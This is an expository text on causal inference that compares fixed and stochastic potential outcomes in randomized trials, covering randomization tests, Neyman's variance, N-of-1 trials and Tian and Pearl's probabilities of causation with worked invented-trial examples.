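Robins and Greenland wrote two papers in 1989 on whether an exposure had caused a person's disease, one for fixed outcomes and one for individual risks, because some results for fixed outcomes don't carry over to individual risks. The second gives each person a probability of disease under each exposure. Lin also uses individual probabilities, but finds the original version awkward for stating assumptions. In Lin's causal Bayes net, each person's probability of recovery depends on who they are and whether they take the treatment. The net has no arrow directly from the lottery to recovery, which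 expresses the assumption that the lottery affects recovery only through the treatment people take.

The unit doesn't have to be a person. Greenland (2005), in *Epidemiologic measures and policy formulation*, says that potential outcomes need not be deterministic and may be parameters of a probability model, such as the expected death rate. His main example is how Yugoslavia's revocation of Kosovo's autonomy affected mortality there in 1999. Here the chance of dying describes a whole population under a policy, and it could be the same even if individual risks were very different.

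VanderWeele and Robins combine individual chances with a theory of mechanisms. Epidemiologists often describe a disease as arising from one of several "sufficient causes", each a set of conditions that together guarantee it. For example, one mechanism might need a gene variant and some background conditions, another a chemical and other conditions, and a third both the variant and the chemical. The third is called a sufficient cause interaction. In the deterministic theory, each person either has the background conditions or doesn't. In the stochastic theory, a person's outcome under each combination of exposures follows a probability distribution, as it would if the background conditions occurred by chance.

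The usual test for such an interaction still works. Suppose that, in an unconfounded comparison, 1% of people with only the variant get the disease, 2% of people with only the chemical do, and 5% of people with both do. If no mechanism needed both, every case among people with both would come from a mechanism that would have worked with the variant alone or the chemical alone. Each person's chance of disease with both would then be at most the sum of their chances with each alone. The same would hold for the averages, so at most 3% of people with both would get the disease. Since 5% do, some mechanism needs both. VanderWeele and Robins prove that the conditions that reveal an interaction when outcomes are fixed also do so when they are stochastic, and apply the result to two examples from genetics.

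### Steyer's expected outcomes

The psychologist Rolf Steyer, of the University of Jena, wanted to restate Rubin's theory entirely in the language of probability. Steyer (2003), in *How to get it all*, begins with a "single-unit trial". Someone draws a person U from a population, that person gets a treatment X, and the researcher records an outcome Y. Rubin's potential outcomes give way to the expected values

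E(Y | X = 1, U = u) and E(Y | X = 0, U = u)

which are the average outcomes of person u with and without treatment. For a yes/no outcome they are the same as p_i(1) and p_i(0). Steyer's later work calls them true outcomes.

In his example, eight people have expected scores without treatment that range from 68 to 138, with an average of 105. With treatment the average is 115, so the average effect is 10, with individual effects from 6 to 14. If each person has an even chance of treatment, the treated and untreated groups will differ by 10 on average. Suppose instead that the lowest scorer gets the treatment with probability 8/9, the next with probability 7/9, and so on up to the highest scorer with probability 1/9. The expected score is then about 103 for people who get the treatment and 117 for people who don't, so a treatment that raises everyone's expected score appears to lower scores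 by about 13 points. Confounding works the same way as it did for the doctor with perfect foresight, so random assignment is just as necessary when individual outcomes are probabilities.

Steyer's definition conditions only on the person and the treatment, which can be too little. A woman who takes aspirin only for her worst headaches may have a worse average outcome with aspirin than without it, even if aspirin always helps her, because her headaches are worse on the days she takes it. *Causal regression models I* (Steyer, Gabler and colleagues, 2000) allows the unit to be a person in a situation, which is close to Imbens and Rubin's definition of a unit.

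The 2016 lecture *Confounder Sigma-Algebra of X with respect to a filtration* extends the theory by conditioning the true outcome on a whole collection of events, using a filtration to order events in time. Roughly, the true outcome is the expected outcome under a treatment, given everything else in the model that precedes or accompanies that treatment. This deals with the aspirin example if the model includes how bad the headache was.

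Steyer and colleagues were also bothered that no data could refute the claim that a difference between two groups equals the average effect. They wanted stricter conditions with consequences that researchers could check. One of Steyer's conditions implies that if we average the mean outcomes of treated men and treated women, weighting them by the shares of men and women in the whole population, we get the mean outcome of all treated people. If we don't, something is confounding the comparison. Mayer, Thoemmes and colleagues (2014), in *Theory and Analysis of Total, Direct, and Indirect Causal Effects*, use testable conditions like this to choose which characteristics to adjust for, and extend the theory to effects that work through an intermediate variable.

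### Is the chance a property of the patient?

Suppose that Mona enters the invented trial, and that the second possibility in the first table of this section is true. Half the patients carry a gene that leaves them with a 0.2 chance of recovery without the drug, and the other half have a 0.6 chance. Everyone has a 0.6 chance with the drug. Before Mona is tested for the gene, her doctor might reasonably give her a 0.4 chance without the drug and an individual effect of 0.2. If the test shows that she is a carrier, her chance without the drug becomes 0.2 and her individual effect becomes 0.4. The test changes only her doctor's description of her, from an average over both kinds of patient to the figures for carriers.

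A further test might split the carriers again. If the world is deterministic, this can go on until every chance is 0 or 1. Mona's own chances are then the ones in the fixed model, and chances between 0 and 1 apply only to descriptions that fit her.

Gelman and Mikhaeil contrast two cases with the same death rates. In one, people play Russian roulette, with a 1/6 or 1/7 chance of death depending on the gun. In the other, doctors treat a fatal snakebite with one of two antidotes. The first fails only in the 1/6 of people with a certain genetic condition, and the second fails only in the 1/7 with a different condition. To tell the cases apart, Gelman and Mikhaeil imagine applying the same treatment to the same person many times. The roulette player would survive some rounds and die in others, but the snakebite patient would always get the same result.

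This is a good test, but its result depends on what we hold constant between repetitions. If we reproduced the exact force of the player's hand, the cylinder would presumably stop at the same chamber every time, and the roulette player would be no different from the snakebite patient. Someone who wants fixed outcomes can count the force as part of the unit, much as Pearl attached potential outcomes to every condition that might affect the response. Gelman's complaint about hidden types then applies, because a unit specified that exactly never occurs twice.

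If some events are undetermined, the splitting stops before every chance reaches 0 or 1. Lewis relied on such chances in his 1986 account of causation, in which one event causes another if it raises the other's chance at that time above what it would otherwise have been. Beckers gives a more practical account of where to stop. His model may include only variables that correspond to real features of the world, which excludes a hidden number invented to make the outcome fixed. It must also include enough of them that adding another cause of the outcome could not improve the prediction. The remaining chances belong to the situation itself. Beckers admits that researchers will rarely know they have such a complete list, except for systems that people have built, such as computer programs and manufacturing processes.

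An individual chance can be a property of a person at a particular moment in particular circumstances, but the number a researcher writes down for a patient is almost always an average over everyone who fits the same description. This averaging matters little for the difference between chances, because Mona's effect before the test, 0.2, is the average of 0.4 for carriers and 0 for everyone else. It matters more for the odds ratio, because a less detailed description will give a smaller odds ratio even if every patient has the same one. For a doctor, the most useful description is usually the most detailed one available before the decision, even if a more detailed one exists.

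### Random outcomes and random treatment rules

Writers on causal inference also use "stochastic" to describe rules that assign treatment at random. *Stochastic direct and indirect effects*, a set of teaching notes, recommends such rules when researchers can't sensibly compare treating everyone with treating no one, for instance because some kinds of patient never get the treatment or because the treatment is a dose that can take any value.

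One rule changes each person's odds of being treated by a factor δ that the researcher chooses. If a person would ordinarily get the drug with probability g, then under the rule in *Stochastic direct and indirect effects* the probability becomes

δg / (δg + 1 − g)

With δ = 4, someone who had a 0.5 probability of getting the drug now gets it with probability 0.8, and someone who had a 0.1 probability now gets it with probability 0.31. The researcher then asks how many people would recover if this rule applied to everyone.

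A rule like this leaves open whether outcomes are fixed. If a rule gives patient i the drug with probability π, the patient's overall chance of recovery is

π p_i(1) + (1 − π) p_i(0)

Suppose a patient receives the drug with probability π = 0.8. If the patient is certain to recover with the drug and certain not to without it, the overall chance of recovery is 0.8, and knowing whether the patient got the drug removes all the uncertainty. If the chance of recovery is instead 0.6 with the drug and 0.4 without it, the overall chance is 0.56, and the outcome is still uncertain after we know the treatment.

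Whether the randomness belongs in the outcome or in the treatment assignment can depend on what we count as the treatment. Gelman and Mikhaeil also describe Russian roulette with fixed outcomes, by treating the state of the chamber as an intermediate treatment. The player dies if the chamber is loaded and lives if it is empty, and choosing a gun means choosing a random rule for assigning chambers. This description is natural if somebody could look into the cylinder and set it. If nobody can, the only available treatment is the choice of gun, and the player's outcome under that treatment is random.

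## What a randomized experiment shows under each model

A statistician who thinks each patient has a fixed outcome under each treatment and one who thinks each patient has a chance of the outcome under each treatment will both estimate an average effect of 0.2 from the invented trial. They may disagree about how precise that estimate is, because they are not estimating quite the same thing. To find out which of them is right about the patients, they would have to treat the same people more than once.

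### The same estimate from the same records

The proof that random assignment gives an unbiased estimate needs one change for the stochastic model. A treated patient's recovery is a draw with probability p_i(1), so its expected value is p_i(1), and p_i(t) replaces Y_i(t) throughout. Averaged over the lottery and the responses, the difference between the arms' recovery rates equals the mean of p_i(1) − p_i(0). The lottery must be independent of the chance events that decide who recovers.

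The same reasoning applies to measurements on a scale. *Counterfactual Uncertainty Quantification of Factual Estimand of Efficacy* (2024) includes a random part in a patient's measurement, because patients have good and bad days, raters differ and laboratories make mistakes. This part resembles the technical errors in Neyman's 1935 model. It averages zero, so it doesn't bias the estimate.

The trial's records cannot show which model is right. Suppose that before the lottery someone draws both outcomes for each patient, using that patient's own chances, and seals them in two envelopes, so that each patient has two fixed outcomes. After the lottery assigns a treatment, someone opens the matching envelope. Every possible set of records is exactly as probable as it would be if the draw took place after treatment. Since the trial opens only one envelope per patient, no analysis of the records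 can show when the draw happened or whether the other envelope ever existed, however large the trial. De Paula and Tamer's proof that the two models imply the same averages uses a similar construction.

### Two hypotheses of no effect

Fisher's hypothesis of no effect is that Y_i(1) = Y_i(0) for every unit. Rubin named it the "sharp null" in 1980 because it determines every missing outcome. If the drug changes nobody's outcome, the 50 patients who recovered in the invented trial would have recovered in either arm, and the lottery alone would have determined how many of them got the drug, with an average of 25. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 30 to 20, in either direction, is about 0.071, which is the p-value of Fisher's randomization test. *A paradox from randomization-based causal inference* quotes Rubin's view of the test as a "stochastic proof by contradiction".

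The corresponding hypothesis in the stochastic model is that the drug changes nobody's chance, so that p_i(1) = p_i(0) for every patient. This doesn't fill in the missing outcomes, since a control patient who recovered might have been unlucky with the drug. Fisher's test is still valid, though. Write p_i for patient i's single chance and y_i for the patient's result, 1 or 0. If the patients' outcomes are independent draws, the probability of any particular list of results is

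Π p_i^(y_i) (1 − p_i)^(1 − y_i)

where the product runs over all the patients. Nothing in it depends on who got the drug. Given the list of results, every way of choosing 50 patients for treatment is therefore still equally likely, and that is all the test requires. The patients' chances can differ from one another by any amount.

The test depends on patients' outcomes being independent of one another. Suppose that all the treated patients get tablets from one batch, which has a 0.5 chance of curing everyone who takes it and otherwise cures nobody. Each control has a separate 0.5 chance of recovery. Every trial will have either 50 or 0 recoveries in the treatment arm, against about 25 among the controls, so the test will nearly always reject the hypothesis that the drug changes nobody's chance of recovery, even though it is true. If the outcome is measured on a scale, the hypothesis must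 be that the drug leaves each patient's whole distribution of outcomes unchanged, not just the average.

*A Closer Look at Testing the "No-Treatment-Effect" Hypothesis in a Comparative Experiment* (Lang, 2015) distinguishes Fisher's test from the permutation test, which people often confuse. Fisher's test treats the outcomes as given and the lottery as random. The permutation test, as Lang describes it, treats the assignment as given and the responses as random. It therefore needs stronger assumptions: people respond independently, they all have the same distribution of outcomes under a given treatment, and their selection for the study is unrelated to how they respond. The proof above relies on the lottery as well as the random responses, so it doesn't need people to be alike.

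If every division of the sample is equally likely, the two tests give the same p-value. In Lang's example, 64 student volunteers at the University of Utah drove a simulator, half of them while using a cell phone. The phone users took about 52 milliseconds longer on average to respond to red lights, and both tests give a p-value of 0.0074. Lang prefers the interpretation based on the lottery, because the volunteers were not a random sample of drivers.

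If outcomes involve chance, Fisher's hypothesis can be false even when a pill doesn't change anyone's chance of recovery. Suppose that every patient has a 0.5 chance of recovery with or without the pill, and that each patient's two potential outcomes are drawn independently. The two outcomes will differ for about half the patients, so Fisher's hypothesis is false. But the test will reject it at most 5% of the time at the usual threshold, because the pill doesn't change any patient's chance of recovery. Under the stochastic model, a small p-value is evidence that the treatment changes somebody's chances, which is usually what the researcher wanted to know.

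Neyman was more interested in a weaker hypothesis, that the average effect is zero. A drug that helps ten patients and harms ten others by the same amount satisfies it. This hypothesis doesn't fill in the missing outcomes either, so there is no exact test. *Randomization Tests for Weak Null Hypotheses in Randomized Experiments* (2018) gets around this by filling them in with an artificial sharp hypothesis. Neyman himself divided the estimate by its standard error and used a normal approximation, which gives a p-value of 0.0075 for the driving experiment.

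### How far the estimate can stray

Let n₁ patients get the drug and n₀ the control, so that N = n₁ + n₀. For fixed outcomes, let S₁² be the variance of Y_i(1) over all N patients, S₀² the variance of Y_i(0), and S_τ² the variance of the individual effects, each with N − 1 as the divisor. For each patient, let

a_i = Y_i(1)/n₁ + Y_i(0)/n₀

The difference between the arms is then

D = Σ T_i a_i − (1/n₀) Σ Y_i(0)

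The second sum is the same whatever the lottery does. The first is the total of a_i for n₁ patients chosen at random from N, and the variance of such a total is n₁n₀/N times the variance of a_i. Twice the covariance of Y_i(1) and Y_i(0) equals S₁² + S₀² − S_τ². Expanding the variance of a_i and substituting this gives

Var(D) = S₁²/n₁ + S₀²/n₀ − S_τ²/N

The estimate is more precise when the drug affects people differently. Moving a patient who always recovers from the control arm to the treatment arm raises D by 2/50, because the treatment arm gains a recovery and the control arm loses one. Moving a patient who never recovers leaves D unchanged, and moving one whom the drug helps or harms raises D by 1/50. Exactly 50 patients must get the drug, so the lottery makes D too high or too low only when it puts too many or too few of the patients who always recover in the treatment arm, relative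 to those who never do. The more patients the drug helps or harms, the fewer there are to cause this imbalance.

In the stochastic model, D varies because of the patients' responses as well as the lottery. If the responses are independent, they add an average of

(1/n₁) × mean of p_i(1)[1 − p_i(1)] + (1/n₀) × mean of p_i(0)[1 − p_i(0)]

to the variance. The lottery adds the amount given by the earlier formula, with p_i(t) in place of Y_i(t). Together they make a formula of the same form as before. S₁² and S₀² now include both the differences between patients' chances and the variation within each patient, but S_τ² is only the variance of p_i(1) − p_i(0).

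Three versions of the invented trial, all with recovery rates of 60% and 40%, have different standard errors:

| The 100 patients | S_τ² | Standard error of D |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's chance rises from 0.4 to 0.6 | 0 | 0.098 |
| Fixed outcomes, 20 helped and none harmed | 0.16 | 0.090 |
| Fixed outcomes, 36 helped and 16 harmed | 0.48 | 0.070 |

The trial can't show which row is correct, because S_τ² depends on both outcomes of the same patient. Neyman's cautious advice here amounts to dropping the last term, which gives 0.098. Lang notes that this is exact when the treatment changes everyone's outcome by the same amount, and mentions a related result published by Copas in 1973. The cautious figure must be too large under the fixed model, because fixed yes/no outcomes can't all change by 0.2, but it may be exact under the stochastic model.

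James Robins used this in 1988. Richardson and Rotnitzky explain in *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2014) that he constructed the narrowest intervals of the usual type that are guaranteed to be wide enough for the average effect on the people in a trial with a yes/no outcome. These intervals can be narrower than the standard one even if that average effect is zero. In the invented trial, for example, a difference of 20 recoveries means the drug must affect at least 20 patients, so the standard error is at most 0.090.

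The narrower interval is valid only for fixed outcomes. If the first row of the table is correct and a researcher uses 0.090, a 95% interval for the average change in patients' chances will contain that change about 93% of the time. The error is small, and the researcher would be using the interval to answer a question it wasn't built for.

### Two targets

Suppose everyone's chance does rise from 0.4 to 0.6, and someone has drawn each patient's two outcomes independently and sealed them in envelopes. On average, the envelopes contain the outcomes in the third row of the table, with 36 patients helped and 16 harmed. The same trial then seems to have two standard errors, 0.098 and about 0.070.

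Both figures are right, but they measure D's distance from different targets. The smaller one measures how far D is likely to be from the average effect on these 100 patients, given what is in their envelopes. If we refilled the envelopes, that average would vary around 0.2 with a standard error of about 0.069. The larger figure measures how far D is likely to be from 0.2 itself, the average change in the patients' chances, so it includes variation from both the random assignment and the filling of the envelopes. The two variances, each about 0.0048, add up to 0.0096, whose square root is 0.098.

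The first target suits a researcher who wants to know what the drug did in this trial, and the second suits one who wants to know what it would do if the same patients fell ill again. *Design-Based Inference under Random Potential Outcomes* warns that estimating the second is harder when all the patients share one environment, because the trial contains only one draw of that environment and adding patients doesn't average out its influence. A trial during one heat wave, however large, can't show how much the drug's effect depends on the weather.

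The disagreement often disappears because the researcher wants to know the effect in a much larger population and treats the 100 patients as a random sample of it. The standard error is then 0.098 in all three rows. Hernán and Robins note that the larger population is usually the one of interest, and that confidence intervals for the effect in it are identical whether individual outcomes are fixed or stochastic, while intervals for the effect in the study sample differ. Real trials rarely draw patients at random from such a population, however, and UC Davis' *Chapter 10*, a set of study notes on Hernán and Robins' textbook, calls it "a useful fiction".

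### One response does not make a responder

Doctors often call the 30 treated patients who recovered "responders" and look for a gene or a blood marker that distinguishes them from the 20 who did not. Senn (2018) argues in *Statistical pitfalls of personalized medicine* that this is usually premature. Twenty of the 50 controls recovered without the drug, so many of the "responders" might have recovered anyway. A patient who recovered once also might not recover the next time.

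Comparing patients with their own earlier condition doesn't solve the problem. Senn describes a woman who enters a trial because her blood pressure is above 130/90 and has a reading of 120/80 after taking the drug. The drug may have lowered it. But her usual pressure may be 125/85, and she may have had a high reading when she enrolled and a low one later.

People tend to make the same mistake with the "number needed to treat". This number is 1 divided by the average effect, so it is 5 in the invented trial, and they conclude that the drug works for one patient in five. Senn discusses a 2005 study in which one ulcer treatment healed 96% of patients after eight weeks and another healed 92%. A later article concluded that only 1 patient in 25 would benefit from the better treatment. But a small improvement in everyone's chances would produce the same healing rates.

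Senn also describes a trial in which 71 patients each took two doses of a drug:

| | Responded to lower dose | Did not respond to lower dose |
|---|---|---|
| Responded to higher dose | 20 | 14 |
| Did not respond to higher dose | 8 | 29 |

Drugs don't normally work at a low dose and fail at a higher one, so the eight patients in the bottom left are surprising if response is a permanent trait. Senn thinks the most likely explanation is that a patient's response varies from one occasion to the next. If the trial had compared two drugs instead of two doses, researchers might have concluded that each drug suits a different kind of patient.

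But some patients were probably more likely than others to do well on both occasions. If all 71 patients had the same chance of responding to a given dose, and their responses on the two occasions were independent, about 36 would have responded to both doses or to neither, but 49 did. The table includes no placebo, so the difference between patients may reflect how ill they were and not how well the drug worked for them.

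### What repeated treatment can add

Suppose the 100 invented patients have a recurring illness and all take the drug in two separate episodes. If 60 of them always recover with the drug and the other 40 never do, nobody's result will change between episodes. If everyone has an independent 0.6 chance of recovering each time, about 48 patients will recover in only one episode.

De Paula and Tamer work out the general rule for people's choices about whether to take a treatment, and the same arithmetic applies to recovery if the experimenter gives everyone the drug. A single round of treatment shows only the total variance, 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, which is the sum of the average variance within patients, p_i(1)[1 − p_i(1)], and the variance of p_i(1) between them. The expected share of patients whose result changes between two rounds is twice the average variance within patients. If 24 of the 100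 change, that average is 0.12, so half of the total variance comes from chance and half from lasting differences between patients. Each further round shows more about how p_i(1) is distributed.

To learn about the drug's effect, researchers also have to repeat the control. In a crossover trial, each person gets both treatments in turn, usually in random order. Commenters under *Epidemiologist Donna Spiegelman sez* discussed a 2019 crossover study in which 20 people spent two weeks on ultra-processed food and two weeks on unprocessed food. One commenter read a graph as showing that 3 of the 20 had results in the opposite direction from the rest. Each person tried each diet only once, so the study can't show whether those three really respond differently or just had an unusual two weeks.

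Senn therefore recommends comparing the treatments at least twice in each patient. In his simulated example, 138 of 200 people improve by more than a cutoff in a first comparison with a placebo. If a second comparison picks out largely the same people, it makes sense to look for what they have in common. Otherwise, the search is futile. N-of-1 trials give one patient each treatment many times, and researchers have used them to study fentanyl for cancer pain and temazepam for sleep problems.

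In the stochastic model, we can estimate an individual's effect by treating the same person many times. Suppose Nora has a migraine every week. She takes the drug for 20 attacks and a placebo for another 20, in random order, and recovers quickly from 12 attacks with the drug and 8 with the placebo. The drug's estimated effect on her probability of quick recovery is 0.2, with a standard error of about 0.15. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 would take nearly 400 attacks, or more than seven years.

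Nora's chances would probably change over seven years, but the method assumes that they don't. De Paula and Tamer spell out this assumption. Each person's chances must stay the same from one occasion to the next, and the draws on different occasions must be independent given those chances. One treatment must not affect the response to the next, and nobody may choose later treatments based on earlier results. If Nora has bad spells that last for months, successive results will resemble each other, and the analyst will mistake the spells for lasting differences between patients.

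Part of this assumption is testable. If it holds, two recoveries followed by a failure on the same treatment are as likely as a failure followed by two recoveries, so a trend over time would count against it. The trend wouldn't show whether the patients were changing, the drug's effects were carrying over, or successive chance outcomes were correlated.

Many treatments can't be repeated. A patient who dies after a transplant can't be treated again, and a degenerative disease will have progressed by the time of a second treatment. For these cases Senn suggests carefully modeling repeated measurements on each patient, which requires assumptions about how the disease would have progressed without treatment.

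## Joint outcomes and the probability that a treatment caused the result

Omar is one of the 30 treated patients who recovered in the invented trial, and he wants to know whether the drug caused his recovery. Treating him again in later episodes could show how much the drug usually helps him, but he is asking about an episode that is over.

Dawid and Musio (2021), in *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects*, use a lawsuit to illustrate Dawid's distinction between asking what a treatment will do and asking whether it caused a past result. In 2014 more than three thousand women sued Pfizer, claiming that its drug Lipitor had given them type 2 diabetes. They had to show that Lipitor can cause diabetes and also that it had caused theirs. The court held that they had not shown that Lipitor can cause diabetes at doses of 10, 20 or 40 milligrams, and left the question open for 80. It found no proof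 in either of the two test cases that the drug had caused the woman's diabetes, and Pfizer won.

When we know that a woman took Lipitor and developed diabetes, we are uncertain only about whether the drug caused it. Courts often apply a "but for" test, in which they consider whether she would have developed diabetes without the drug.

### Three probabilities of causation

Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, define three quantities for questions of this kind. In terms of the trial, they are:

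| Quantity | Meaning | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of necessity | A treated patient who recovered would not have recovered without the drug | P(Y(0) = 0 given T = 1, Y = 1) |
| Probability of sufficiency | A control patient who did not recover would have recovered with the drug | P(Y(1) = 1 given T = 0, Y = 0) |
| Probability of necessity and sufficiency | A patient would recover with the drug and not without it | P(Y(1) = 1 and Y(0) = 0) |

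Omar's question is about necessity, and Gina's was about sufficiency. In the fixed model, the probability of necessity and sufficiency is the share of patients the drug would help.

Unlike the average effect, all three probabilities depend on the joint distribution of a patient's Y(0) and Y(1). *Bounding Causes of Effects with Mediators* therefore introduces the pair of potential outcomes only when it turns to causes of effects.

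Random assignment makes the treatment unrelated to the patients' potential outcomes, so the probability of necessity is the share of patients helped divided by the share who would recover with the drug. With fixed outcomes, the drug could help between 20 and 60 of the 100 patients, and 60 would recover with it. The probability of necessity is therefore between 20/60 and 60/60, or between 1/3 and 1. The probability of sufficiency has the same limits, because 60 patients would fail to recover without the drug. In general, if r₁ and r₀ are the recovery rates with and without the drug, Tian and Pearl's limits are

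max(0, r₁ − r₀) / r₁ ≤ probability of necessity ≤ min(r₁, 1 − r₀) / r₁

A larger trial would estimate r₁ and r₀ more precisely, but the interval would stay just as wide.

More detailed records can narrow the range of possible values for the probability of necessity. If the records show who carries Mona's gene, which lowers the recovery rate without the drug from 60% to 20%, that probability is at least 2/3 for carriers and at most 2/3 for everyone else. For all patients together, the upper limit falls from 1 to 0.83, while the lower limit stays at 1/3.

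Outside a trial, a person's decision to take a treatment may be evidence about their likely outcome. In *The Probability of Causation*, a woman called Ann takes an aspirin for a headache. An onlooker might infer that her headache is unusually bad and that she will probably do worse than most people, with or without the tablet. Ann already knows how bad the headache is, so she learns nothing new from her decision. She and the onlooker could therefore reasonably assign different probabilities to the same causal claim.

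If we assume that the drug harms nobody, it helps exactly 20 patients in the invented trial, and the probability of necessity is 1/3. Epidemiologists often report this figure, the excess rate divided by the rate among the exposed, as the share of cases "attributable" to an exposure. Tian and Pearl object to the name, because the figure is only a lower limit on the probability of necessity unless the exposure never prevents the outcome. The figure equals 1 − 1/RR, where RR is the relative risk, r₁/r₀. Courts have often required a relative risk above 2 before holding a company responsible. Without confounding, a relative risk above 2 does guarantee that the probability of necessity is more than one half. But the probability may also exceed one half when the relative risk is only 1.5, as in the trial, so the rule can turn away people with good claims.

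### What a trial and ordinary records show together

Combining a trial with records of what people chose to take can sometimes determine the probability that a treatment caused the result. Tian and Pearl invent a lawsuit over the death of a Mr. A, who chose to take a painkiller. In a randomized trial, 16 in every 1,000 people die with the drug and 14 die without it. The manufacturer says that the drug is barely dangerous, and the trial alone would suggest that it caused only 2 of every 16 deaths among people who took it.

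A second study follows 2,000 people who chose for themselves whether to take the drug. Two of the 1,000 who took it died, as did 28 of the 1,000 who did not. By the trial's figures, 28 of these 2,000 people would have died if nobody had taken the drug. The 28 non-users who died account for all of them, so no user would have died without the drug. The 2 users who died, including Mr. A, therefore died because of it, and the probability of necessity is 1, apart from sampling error.

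Tian and Pearl chose these numbers to produce a striking result. In their example, terminally ill patients avoid the drug for some reason, which makes a dangerous drug look safe in the ordinary records. The argument also holds if outcomes are stochastic. If users' average chance of dying without the drug is 0, then each user's chance is 0, so a user who died would have lived without it.

### Moving chance into a hidden variable

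Most cases are less clear, and the answer depends on the joint distribution of Y(0) and Y(1). Pearl's structural causal models assume a definite answer, which they represent by moving all the randomness from the mechanism into a hidden "response variable". For a drug and a yes/no outcome, the response variable needs only four values, one for each response type.

Different mixtures of types that fit the invented trial imply different probabilities of necessity:

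| Always recovers | Never recovers | Helped | Harmed | Probability of necessity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 20 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 24 | 24 | 36 | 16 | 0.6 |
| 0 | 0 | 60 | 40 | 1 |

In the top row, each patient has one hidden number, and in the middle row, two independent ones. In the bottom row, each patient again has one number, but recovers with the drug if that number is below 0.6 and without the drug if it is above 0.6. No trial could distinguish these mechanisms, but they imply very different answers to Omar's question.

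The same method works for outcomes on a scale. De Lara (2025), in *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models*, imagines a randomized trial of doses from 0 to 10. The average health score is about 7.8 at dose 4 and 9.7 at dose 6, and scores vary around the average in the same way at every dose. Alice received dose 4 and scored only 5. We want to know what she would have scored at dose 6.

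If a patient is always the same distance above or below the average, Alice would have scored about 6.9. In another model, patients who do badly at low doses do equally well at high ones, so she would have scored about 12.6. In a third, a patient's scores at nearby doses are similar but not perfectly matched, which gives a range centered on 8.0. All three models fit the trial equally well. De Lara concludes that an analyst has to choose among them, and proposes a way of writing causal models that separates this choice from the parts an experiment can test.

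### Whether the hidden variables are real

The choice would have a right answer if the response variable represented something in the patient. For Tian and Pearl, the hidden variables summarize whatever the researchers did not record, including people's physiology, medical history and state of mind, and the time and manner of treatment. Probabilities represent our ignorance of these details. Pearl calls this a quasi-deterministic view of causation. But he wrote in 2011 that the value of a response variable might represent either a set of relevant characteristics or just a person's identity, such as a name.

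Dawid and Vanessa Didelez replied in 2012 that these are very different things. A name is only a label, but if the response variable stands for characteristics, anyone who measured them could predict without error how the person would respond to each treatment. In a passage that Beckers quotes, they describe such determinism as "out of favour as a general scientific or philosophical principle" and find it an odd basis for a theory of causality.

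A defender of fixed outcomes can avoid determinism by appealing to conditional excluded middle and saying that there is simply a fact about what Omar would have done without the drug. The response variable is then just the list of his potential outcomes. Dawid and Musio find it hard to give such a list any real-world meaning, since nobody could observe all of its entries. They also point out that it weakens a standard argument about randomization. Random assignment is obviously independent of a patient's existing physiology, but it is less obvious why it must be independent of a list of hypothetical results, unless we assume that the list is already a characteristic of the patient before assignment.

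If the hidden variable is a lasting trait, the same treatment would give the same person the same result every time. Dawid and Musio think this is unreasonable in most settings, and say the variable should normally include whatever is specific to the occasion, such as random error. Tian and Pearl partly agree. They think it is reasonable to treat hidden conditions as constant in machines and as approximately constant in patients' genes, but less reasonable in economies, where outside shocks keep occurring.

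Beckers argues that the hidden variable may not exist even if the world is deterministic. In a medical version of the argument, a patient's body can be in one of three states, and no finer description is possible. In state a the patient recovers fully, in state b partly and in state c not at all. A doctor's test shows only whether the patient is in state a. Some patients who are not in state a recover partly and others don't recover, so a model based on the test has to give probabilities for their outcomes.

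To make this model deterministic, we would have to add a hidden variable that separates b from c. In Pearl's framework, any value of one background variable can occur with any value of another, so the new variable would also have to take both of its values among patients in state a. This would divide state a into two kinds, which is impossible if state a has no finer description. In that case, no real property could be the hidden variable, so the chances in the doctor's model cannot come from a cause she forgot to list.

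Beckers answers the objection that the doctor should use a better test by arguing that nobody has an independent rule for which variables are good enough, and that many useful causal terms, such as "civil war" and "inflation", have no agreed translation into exact physical states. This is a good defense of using chances in a causal model, but a weaker argument against a definite answer to Omar's question. His body was in some exact state, and in a deterministic world that state, with a full description of the alternative, would settle what would have happened. Beckers considers computing the answer from this finer description. One obstacle is that "take the patient out of state a" doesn't specify whether to put the patient in b or c, which is again the problem of hidden versions of a treatment.

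### Independent outcomes, given all the causes

If some chance remains after we have listed every cause, we need another way to answer Omar. In his 2000 paper against counterfactuals, Dawid suggested treating the outcomes under the two treatments as independent, given all the causes of the outcome. Robins and Greenland made the same assumption in their reply to him. Galhotra and Halpern have since developed it into general methods in *Intervention and Conditioning in Causal Bayesian Networks* (2024), as has Beckers, who proves that the methods give the same answers for all three probabilities of causation.

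If Omar hadn't taken the drug, a card from the other of Lin's decks would have determined his outcome, and the card he actually got would have had no influence on it. The probability that he would not have recovered is therefore 1 − p_i(0). If everyone in the trial has a 0.6 chance of recovery with the drug and a 0.4 chance without it, the probability of necessity is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. The probability of sufficiency is also 0.6, and the probability of necessity and sufficiency is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. These figures are in the middle row of the table of mixtures.

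Beckers also reaches 0.6 without assuming that both outcomes exist. He keeps the observed result for the treatment the patient received and leaves the probabilities under the other treatment unchanged.

The assumption applies within each patient, so the answer for a group depends on how the patients' chances vary:

probability of necessity = mean of p_i(1)[1 − p_i(0)] / mean of p_i(1)

Suppose that half of the patients have a mild illness, with a 0.9 chance of recovery with the drug and 0.7 without it, and that the other half have a severe one, with chances of 0.3 and 0.1. The overall recovery rates are still 60% and 40%. Of 100 patients given the drug, we expect 45 mild and 15 severe ones to recover. The probability of necessity is 0.3 for the mild patients and 0.9 for the severe ones, so the average among those who recover is (45 × 0.3 + 15 × 0.9) / 60 = 0.45. A doctor who didn't know about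 severity and assumed that all patients were alike would get 0.6.

### Is independence only a stipulation?

A critic could say that Beckers has just picked one of the many mechanisms that fit the data, and the choice isn't obviously neutral. *Counterfactual spaces* (Park, Yang and Icard, 2026) describes how much information an actual world and an imagined one might share, from none (independence) to complete synchronization. Most familiar theories keep the two worlds as similar as possible apart from the treatment, so Alice's poor score at dose 4 is a reason to expect a poor score at dose 6, whereas under independence it is irrelevant.

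The reply is that independence follows from listing all the causes. If Alice scored badly because she was frail, then frailty is a cause and belongs in the model. Once it is included, it lowers her expected score at dose 6, and her score at dose 4 gives no further information about that score. Galhotra and Halpern accept that independence would be the wrong assumption if some unrecorded factor affected the outcome under both treatments. They consider it appropriate when all the direct causes are observable and nothing else affects the outcome except through them.

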